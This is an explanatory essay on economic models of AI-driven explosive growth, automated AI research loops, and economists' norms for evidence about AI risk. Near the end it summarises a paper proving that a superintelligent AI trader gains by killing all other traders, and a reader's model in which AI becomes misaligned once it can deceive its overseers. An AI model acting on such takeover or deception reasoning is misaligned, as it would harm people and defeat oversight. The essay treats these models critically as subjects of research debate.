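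In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do all the tasks the economy needs, because people are then no longer the scarce input.

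Jones and Tonetti agree with the logic, since growth explodes in their model too once machines have taken over the last human tasks. The disagreement is about when that will happen. The blogger attributes the slow growth in the model almost entirely to the low elasticity, but both simulations use the same elasticity, and one has growth of nearly 10 percent in 2040. Most of the difference comes from how fast machines are assumed to improve. The argument for robots by 2030 relies on rapid progress in cognitive tests and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. This assumption is the weakest step, because robots have long lagged behind software.

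### Physical limits, regulation and demand for human work

Ramani and Wang gather reasons why some tasks might stay slow. One is that much of the economy is physical. They describe a research process with two steps, summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI does only the first, scientists still have to do the second before there is a new paper to summarise. Another reason is that much knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it cannot fully write it down. For example, a detailed recipe is not enough to make someone a good cook. An AI system may have to learn tacit skills on the job.

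Some of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts have aged badly. They relayed warnings that increasing the computing power used for training tenfold was impractical, and that good text data might run out by 2026. In his May 2026 slides, Jones reported that one of Anthropic's models had outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Driving shows that automating a physical task can take a long time and still succeed. Ramani and Wang cited a review of 31 forecasts about self-driving cars, which found that all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. By 2026 Jones was using Uber drivers as his example of workers whose every task AI can do, though he added that this had taken more than twenty years since an important American robot race in 2005.

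Regulation can preserve a bottleneck after the technical problem has been solved. Drivers on the London Underground earn nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. Ramani and Wang point to housing, energy, transport and health care, where rules and complex physical processes slow change. These industries make up more than a third of the American economy. If they did not change at all and everything else became free, Jones and Tonetti's formula would limit output to three times its old level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 1.6 times with 0.3. Workers who moved into these industries would raise both limits. But rules can change, and keeping them means giving up more as the machines they exclude get better. These rules also do little to stop an AI company from automating its own research.

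Customers may also prefer that people do some jobs. Schools motivate children as well as teach them facts, and chess has flourished even though computers play far better than any human. Cafes still employ baristas, although machines can already pour coffee. As people grow richer, they may spend more of their income on what they want other people to do for them. FAI's essay accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming, but argues that someone must eventually consume the output and describes growth of 30 percent a year for long as hard to imagine.

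This argument is stronger for consumer spending than for the economy as a whole. Owners of capital could spend much of their income on more machines, and there is no need to prefer human workers in a chip factory. FAI's essay argues that continuing to invest this way would lead to overinvestment like that behind China's empty cities, but unlike an empty apartment block, a chip factory can make products that speed up research. As Trammell and Korinek's exception showed, capital can multiply rapidly while workers keep a constant share of income. A preference for human baristas could therefore keep many people in work and hold down measured growth without slowing the production of new machines.

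## When automated research would produce runaway growth

Between 2020 and 2026, economists and AI researchers expressed the conditions for an intelligence explosion in terms of a few parameters. Trammell and Korinek's early survey brought together models in which advanced AI raises growth a little, models in which growth keeps accelerating, and models in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Choosing among them requires knowing the values of parameters such as how easily machines replace workers and how quickly ideas run out.

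Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up that problem in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He argued that AI could restore the old loop between people and ideas, which had stopped working around 1900, because an economy can turn output into AI workers. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a new loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that he tentatively gave it a 30 percent chance of happening this century, assuming people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

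### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides and tried to quantify them. They counted growth as runaway only if world output was at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster would not count. They found three arguments in favour.

The first concerns returns to scale. If AI can do all the work, the economy can build more of every input. With technology fixed, doubling the inputs doubles output. But some of the extra output pays for research that improves technology, so output more than doubles and the next round is bigger. How much bigger depends on the returns to research, r. If research effort keeps growing by 1 percent a year, technology grows by r percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu used an r of 0.32, which comes from Bloom and colleagues and is equivalent to the φ of −2.1 for the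 whole economy. Growth explodes if r plus the returns to scale in production exceeds one. Even with ideas getting harder to find this quickly, doubling all inputs would only need to raise output by about 60 percent.

The second argument requires AI workers that are cheap to build, but no technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu put the human brain's computation at 10^15 operations a second and calculated that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and each AI were as productive as an average American worker, the economy would grow by 30 percent a year when people invest about a fifth of output. Growth in this model is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. If an AI worker costs ten times as much, growth falls to 6 percent, and estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain by more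 than a factor of ten. The model also assumes that AI workers wear out at a rate far below 30 percent a year, which is optimistic for chips that become obsolete within a few years.

The third argument is that automation might happen quickly. An economy that becomes five times larger over six years grows by 31 percent a year, even if growth then returns to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed these arguments against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for human-made goods. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries coordinated for a long time. They complained that many of the other objections weren't quantified. A physical limit, for example, matters only if it is close enough to stop a tenfold acceleration. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and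 warned against much confidence in that figure. Their first two arguments concern an economy where AI can replace nearly all human labour, so they are no reply to economists who doubt that AI will become that capable.

### When better software produces enough researchers

An intelligence explosion inside an AI company would have to work with a narrower loop, at least at first. Better software would supply more automated researchers, while the number of chips and the rest of the economy stayed much the same. The condition for this loop comes from the idea production function that Jones introduced in 1995:

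dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour, δ is a constant and β, as before, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers C, then L = CA, which gives the exponent in Ord's exposition:

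dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if λ > β and falls if λ < β. Since r equals λ/β in this model, λ > β is the same condition as r > 1.

Of the following two cases, only one produces runaway growth. In both, software efficiency initially triples every year, which is roughly its recent pace.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
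|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Up 7% | Down 7% |
| Doubling time at the start | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Doubling time after five years | 3.4 months | 11.7 months |
| Efficiency after five years | 2,900 times | 80 times |
| Long run | Infinite after 9 years | Growth falls towards zero |

Even the loop that fizzles out makes software 80 times as efficient in five years, so a value of r just under one does not imply stagnation.

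One can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software has been improving at a constant rate, the growing number of researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. r is therefore the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this way of inferring r from past growth the conventional approach. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson had joined. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. In that case, the first systems able to automate AI development fully might produce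 dramatically better ones within months, on the same computers.

Other researchers have applied the method to particular fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gathers estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one:

| Evidence | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
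|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields of AI | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cost of running and training models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These values are far above the 0.32 for the economy as a whole, and most of the central estimates are above one. But most of the ranges include values on both sides of one, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would sustain itself. The method may also overstate the values, because AI companies acquired far more computers over the same years that they hired more researchers. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff alone credits the researchers with discoveries that depended on the extra computers.

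The equation also treats the loop as continuous, though training a new model can take months. Ord showed the effect of such delays using a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which resembles Yudkowsky's. In it, computers take two years to double in speed and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than three months, there are only five doublings by year four, a 32-fold gain, and from then on speed rises at a constant rate of 16-fold a year. Ord proved that, however large the gain from each round, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If an explosion happens, Ord expects growth to climb from the pace set by human researchers to a much faster one set by machines, hold there for a while, and then level off. Ord's argument weakens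 the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for a very rapid rise.

### Why 13 percent might be enough

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it helps make more chips. It estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops are probably slower, since new equipment and factories take time to build.

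*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such loops into a single model. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth explodes if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Whether they are depends on the labour share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13 percent.

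A simplified version of the model shows where such a low number comes from. In it, the amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. Each activity has a weight, which for hardware and software research is r. For chips, r is about 5, since the 21 doublings of performance under Moore's law took only about four doublings of research effort. For software, r is assumed to be 1. Producing goods and services also has a weight of 1, since extra output buys extra chips in proportion. Other research has a weight of 0.32 divided by the labour share, or about 0.5. Growth explodes if the weights, each multiplied by the share of that activity's tasks that AI does, add up to more than one.

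| Activity | Weight | Contribution if AI does 13.3% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research on computer hardware | 5 | 0.67 |
| Research on AI software | 1 | 0.13 |
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 0.13 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.00 |

Two thirds of the total comes from hardware research. In their column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final production. The simplified version gives a ratio of five, but in either case the result depends heavily on the history of Moore's law. If the returns to hardware research fell from 5 to 2 because chips were nearing physical limits, the threshold would rise to 22 percent. With no returns at all, it would be 40 percent.

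The same sum explains the paper's most dramatic simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. A singularity arrives within six years. Software contributes 1, exactly the threshold, and the other sectors add about 0.33. Even with the chess estimate of 0.83 for software, the total would be 1.16. Growth can therefore explode even if the software loop doesn't sustain itself, provided that modest automation elsewhere adds enough.

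Growth also responds very unevenly to automation in this model. The economy's long-run growth rate doubles when AI does 8 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive at 13 percent. An economist who extrapolated from the doubling would greatly underestimate the effect of the next few points of automation.

### The assumption behind the threshold

All of this assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one, as in Zeira's model, which rules out bottlenecks. If AI does 13 percent of tasks and the amount of AI labour rises a millionfold, total effective labour rises sixfold, and another millionfold increase would multiply it by six again. With an elasticity of 0.5, total effective labour can't rise by more than 15 percent, however much AI labour is added. With 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti used, the limit is 6 percent.

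The 13 percent threshold therefore does not apply in an economy with bottlenecks, where automating a fixed 13 percent of tasks could never produce an explosion. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, calling bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. But they argue that AI's share of tasks need not stay fixed, and growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The dispute is then over how fast AI takes over the remaining human tasks, rather than how many tasks it does.

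### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked out how fast is fast enough for runaway growth within AI research. The standard equation adds up research labour as if it were all of one kind, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. To use Tadepalli's example, the equation implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

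Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. With an elasticity of substitution between research tasks below one, an explosion needs enough of both:

- If AI gets cheaper without becoming more capable, the human tasks hold everything up, as in Baumol's account.
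- If AI becomes more capable without getting cheaper, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of research labour hardly grows.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed one for an explosion to occur. Aghion and colleagues found no explosion if people keep a fixed share of essential tasks. In Tadepalli's model, which refines this result, people always keep some share, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough.

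To calculate the figure for efficiency, Tadepalli combined estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, then divided the result by the growth in AI companies' staff. This gives the 1.07 in the table above, just above the threshold for runaway growth.

Capability was harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously required people. A little under half of the rise in time horizons comes from better software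 rather than more computing power. On these figures, software progress alone removes about 69 percent of the remaining human work each year, and about 28 percent would be enough for runaway growth. The corresponding value of r is 3.45.

The capability estimate seems to leave a comfortable margin, but it relies the most on unproven assumptions. It assumes that research tasks differ only in length, and it takes their distribution from one set of tests. Ord points out that even an infinite METR horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the tests. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. If the last human tasks in AI research require those abilities, AI won't take over a steady percentage of them each year.

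Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The analysis is more useful as a guide to what to measure, since knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. At the central estimate, reducing the returns on efficiency by about 6 percent would prevent the explosion.

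### The 15 percent threshold and the 9 percent estimate

The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues avoids the need to specify how people and AI combine in research. Their condition follows the loop around and multiplies the strength of each link. The product must exceed one:

(return to research) × (research gain per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better software) > 1

For the first link, they take both software efficiency and research effort to be growing threefold a year, so the return is 1. For the third, Epoch's data give 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle link, the effect of capability on research effort, is unknown. For runaway growth, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. At that value, doubling efficiency adds enough capability to double research effort,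 which is just enough to double efficiency again.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so just switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by 15 percent, which is a lot for one point.

The threshold depends on a rate of software progress that researchers have not agreed on. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates. Keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year, they imply:

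| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9 percent would already be above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. As evidence of faster growth, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

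The 9 percent figure is no more certain. It is an average since coding agents appeared in February 2025 and relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research may also speed up less than engineers' work does, because it needs computers too.

An average also would not show whether the gain per point was rising. If the gain started at zero and rose steadily, an average of 9 percent would put the gain from the latest point at about 17 percent, which is over the threshold. The same calculation with the upper figure from METR's survey gives about 9 percent. So the data fit a loop that is still well short of sustaining itself, but they don't rule out one that has just begun to.

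Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the research gain from each extra point of capability, and it points to a weaker feedback loop. Older estimates imply that one extra point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. Multiplying that figure by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the research gain per point. To reach the threshold, AI researchers would have to take up half the budget if the figure is 30 percent, and all of it if the figure is 15 percent. No laboratory publishes this share, and the estimates date from 2023, before coding agents existed.

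### Would experiments hold up the loop?

Tadepalli's model leaves out what may be the most important bottleneck, the computers researchers use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of released models. Automated researchers might come up with a thousand times as many ideas and still have to share the same chips to test them.

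How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of research, and automation multiplies the labour by a hundred while computing power stays the same. Research output almost doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises thirtyfold if it is 2, because researchers can then make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. Their results were inconclusive, and published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Staff and chips have both been growing two- or threefold a year, so it is hard to separate their effects.

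Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, experiments need less compute as software becomes more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. But if researchers can't trust an idea until it works at the scale of the largest models, a fixed stock of chips allows only a few tests, however many researchers there are.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that most gains in AI efficiency depend on scale. They retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with model size contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If a fixed stock of computers allowed only those other gains, efficiency would grow by 9 percent a year instead of tripling. Dividing that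 rate by the growth in staff would give an r of about 0.1, and the software loop would die out almost at once.

But the record may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have several times more computing power each year, so they had much more reason to seek improvements that help at larger scale than ones that help with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility in an appendix, and past data cannot rule it out because computing power never stopped growing.

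Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide better evidence, in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is a survey that asks research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

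## What economists accept as evidence

Economists most trust evidence from randomised experiments like the one Cunningham and colleagues proposed. Hardly any of the early case for an intelligence explosion rested on such evidence. Its supporters argued from evolution, long historical trends and thought experiments, mostly in essays and blog posts. Economists may have ignored the case because it was weak, or because it came in a form their profession does not reward.

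The Nobel laureate Akerlof (2020) argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics favours "hard" research over "soft", and so neglects important subjects that are difficult to study with hard methods. On Akerlof's scale, physics is at the hard end and history at the soft end. Within economics, numbers count as harder than interviews, and showing that one thing causes another counts as particularly hard, according to Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as ‘soft’*. One reason Akerlof gave for the bias is that referees can judge a paper's rigour more easily than its importance.

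*The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (Noy and Noy, 2022) applies this argument to research on the distant future, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It describes three kinds of paper that economists know how to judge: mathematical theory, estimates of cause and effect, and models with numbers taken from data. A forecast of when AI will automate research might need some theory, recent evidence and expert opinion, so it would fit none of the three.

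### Data before scenarios

Economists would rather measure what has happened than describe what might happen. This protects them from the common mistake of finding a story more believable as it gets more detailed. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of happening, even though every step sounds reasonable.

In practice, though, economists who prefer good data end up relying on recent data. Noy and Noy point out that most large datasets begin in the 1980s or 1990s and mainly cover rich countries, where growth has been fairly steady. They leave out the long acceleration in growth before then, which is the best historical evidence that runaway growth is possible.

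There is no data on an intelligence explosion because one has never happened, but there is data relevant to the conditions for one. Computer chess ratings go back decades, so economists could have estimated the returns to research in that field well before 2015. The people who eventually did so mostly worked outside economics departments. A lack of data therefore explains only part of why economists said so little about the subject.

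### Identified causal effects

Over the past few decades, economists have come to prize causal identification, which means separating the effect of one thing from everything else that changed at the same time. The cleanest design is a randomised trial. Failing that, economists look for an accident of history or policy that affected some people and not others. Noy and Noy write that journals often care more about the strength of the design than the importance of the question. As a result, there can be hundreds of papers on whether particular factors affect an outcome, but very few on which causes matter most.

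The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported illustrates what this norm guards against. The engineers may have misjudged their own output, and the keenest users of AI may already have been the fastest programmers. A company could avoid both problems by giving a new model to a random half of its engineers and comparing what the two halves produce.

Such a trial can measure one link in the loop of AI improving AI, but not the whole loop's effect on growth, because there is no second world economy without AI to compare with ours. A precise estimate of today's effects may also be of little use for predicting later ones. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth responds so unevenly to automation that even a perfect measurement of automation's early effects would give no warning of an explosion.

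Noy and Noy mainly object that economists treat identification as pass or fail and disregard evidence that fails. Someone who reasons in probabilities would use that evidence too. If they give an explosion a 5 percent chance, then see evidence that is three times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't, they should raise the chance to about 14 percent. This is a sensible way to think about an event without precedent. But the factor of three is a judgement, and researchers who can choose such numbers freely may choose the ones that suit them. Nobody can meet the identification standard for the explosion as a whole, but it is a good standard for the separate links, where researchers have barely begun to meet it.

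### Formal models and past data

An author who writes an argument as mathematics has to state its assumptions. In Good's case, the missing premise became a condition on φ. Economists can analyze an unprecedented event this way, and Aghion and colleagues had done so by 2017. Economists also want the numbers in a model to come from past data, which is much harder to achieve.

Climate economics had already run into this problem. In Nordhaus's climate model, the share of world output lost to warming is

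D = 0.00236 × ΔT²

where ΔT is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming cost 2.1 percent of output, and six degrees cost 8.5 percent. Noy and Noy object that the formula allows no uncertainty about the 0.00236 and no chance of a catastrophe. They blame economists' reluctance to use expert opinion about events that have not happened before. The formula gives a precise answer for six degrees, although no modern economy has ever operated in such a climate.

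The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed catastrophic losses in a 2009 paper. Suppose a loss twice as large is always at least half as probable. Then each doubling adds at least as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost–benefit analysis breaks down in such cases. He admitted that he could not answer every question this raised, but thought it wrong to treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. The paper appeared in a refereed journal, so economists could publish work on unprecedented disasters, at least when it took the form of a theorem.

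Charles Jones did the same for AI. He presented a paper on AI and extinction in May 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it the following year. In its simplest version, AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as people use it, and each year of use brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, expected well-being is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start and u is the well-being that a given level of consumption brings. Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton series of online talks, summarised the result. On basic assumptions, people should use the AI for 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and there has been a one in three chance of extinction.

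These numbers follow if g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent, and people at the start value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, it equals 6 + 0.1T, and multiplying by the chance of survival gives a total that peaks at 40 years. The answer changes greatly with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives:

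| Relative risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

In the second row, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last. Even an economic singularity that made consumption infinite would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Jones found one large exception. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people could reasonably accept more risk, because they would be weighing lives saved against lives lost.

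Nobody has data on the 1 percent risk. Jones assumed it and worked out what followed, and he cautioned in Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that his results were neither predictive nor prescriptive. Because the paper was pure theory, he did not have to show that its numbers came from historical data.

### Peer review and the papers that got through

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who also work on economic growth, had much less success with *The Economics of p(doom)*. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* reported their main findings. If people are as averse to risk as research suggests, they should accept advanced AI only if the chance that it causes extinction is below one in 100,000. Even if people are considerably less averse to risk, they should be willing to give up over 90 percent of all consumption to prevent the danger.

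Growiec wrote in an online post that audiences at conferences and seminars had received the paper well, but editors had rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One editor, at the interdisciplinary journal *Futures*, wrote that the topic was outside the journal's scope. When another editor sent it out, the referees recommended rejection. One called the assignment of probabilities "highly subjective" and said it lacked empirical support, and the other complained of a lack of facts. The first referee also found the definitions too abstract, and another objection concerned the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed.

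This account comes only from Growiec, who admitted to being sour about the rejection. The only journal he named is not an economics journal, so the case is weak evidence about economics editors in particular. The complaint about probabilities seems misplaced. Growiec replied that the central argument did not depend on any specific probability, and Jones's 1 percent was no less subjective. The recommended limits on risk range from one in three in Jones's logarithmic case to one in 100,000 in Growiec and Prettner's, which suggests that assumptions about well-being matter at least as much as the probabilities. But the objection about takeover was fair, because the expected loss would be smaller if people sometimes regained control.

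Peer review guards against errors that authors miss and that most readers have no time to look for. Referees can check a model's logic even when the event it describes has no precedent, so in principle this is the easiest norm to meet. But an editor must first agree to send the paper out, and economists' careers depend heavily on five journals. Noy and Noy write that even a paper in *Nature* or *Science* brings an economist much less reward than one in those five. Review is also slow, a particular problem with AI. Growiec remarked that economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 when people are already using GPT-5.

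Noy and Noy reported in December 2022 that the speculative papers on AI by prominent economists were all either unpublished or book chapters. They added that economists widely regard book chapters as a place for papers that good journals will not take. The paper by Aghion and colleagues had appeared as a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. Growiec welcomed a later invited volume from the bureau as one of the few official outlets for the subject. Invitations let well-known economists write about it without first persuading a sceptical editor, but they help unknown economists less.

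Publishing on these subjects was slow and difficult but possible. Noy and Noy's list left out Nordhaus's paper on the singularity, which a refereed journal published six years after the first draft. It includes tests on past data, which the discipline's norms favour. Growiec had also published an article on existential risk from AI in 2024, in a journal based in Vilnius. One reader of the post reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections.

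### Cowen's demand for models

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, turned these norms into a public challenge, though he first argued something different. In March 2023, he wrote in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he helps run, that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of catastrophe. He argued that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, so every specific scenario for AI was unlikely, and people should go ahead with the technology. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 33 percent. Alexander's objection is sound, because many unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a substantial chance of one.

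Two months later, Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. A forum thread, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him saying that in about 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". For Covid and climate change, he said, people can examine the models and test them against data. He also had a political reason to set a high standard. According to the episode description reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to prevent an uncertain harm.

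The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a model will not help much if nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Cowen could reasonably answer that anyone who claims to foresee them should at least set out their assumptions. But he understated how much modelling existed. Hanson had modelled an economy of machine workers in 2001, and Aghion and colleagues had worked out the conditions for an explosion. Cowen was closer to the truth about extinction. A reader in the thread suggested a report by Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps towards catastrophe. Jones presented his own model that same month, but it assumes a yearly chance of extinction without explaining how extinction would happen.

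One reader built a small model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then much worse once they can deceive their overseers. The reader said Cowen agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Another called any mathematical modelling at this stage a pretence of knowledge. A commenter in *Tyler Cowen's challenge* asked how anyone ten million years ago could have modelled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to those of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend pointed to the invention of weapons. The last reply is the best because it accepts the value of models and shows why the second half of Cowen's demand, testing them against data, can't be met in advance.

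*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* took up the challenge. Its author, who thought AI risk writers had mostly ignored Cowen, started from a textbook economy in which people own goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. One trader is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading begins and take what they own. The paper proves that, in this model, killing everyone else is always at least as good for the AI as trading. For example, an AI that starts with a tenth of all goods can end up with all of them by killing the other traders.

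The author conceded that this felt "almost like cheating", since the model assumes that the AI can kill everyone, which is exactly what sceptics doubt. The model also has no production, so the AI loses nothing by killing people who might have worked for it. The exercise does help locate the disagreement, because a critic has to say whether the AI would lack the means, have different goals, or gain more from living people. But the proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true.

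In June 2025 Cowen claimed vindication over AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence that was backed by a forecasting model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist writing as titotal (2025) criticised the model in detail. The model gave about 40 percent weight to a curve on which the length of tasks AI systems can handle keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, task length becomes infinite after 40 months, however short the tasks are at the start. When titotal tried a starting length of 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a 5.8 percent chance of a superhuman programmer within the year.

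In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen quoted titotal's list of errors in AI 2027 and wrote that for years he had been saying that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". AI 2027 supports only part of this, because it already had a formal model and the errors were in that model. The model did let titotal find the errors by entering an absurd number and checking the output, which nobody can do with a purely verbal scenario. Another of titotal's findings was that a different simple curve fitted the past data equally well and gave drastically different forecasts, a problem that applies to journal papers as much as to blog posts.

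In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the critique and accepted several of its points, including that the nanosecond result revealed a fault. He thought Cowen's conclusion was "absurd years ago" and equally absurd now. He considered traditional peer review completely broken in this field, and in his view the open criticism was the peer review. Titotal had let the forecasters comment on a draft, shared the code and published the objections, and the forecasters had revised their model. One of them also moved his median date from 2027 to 2028, though he did so because of events since publication.

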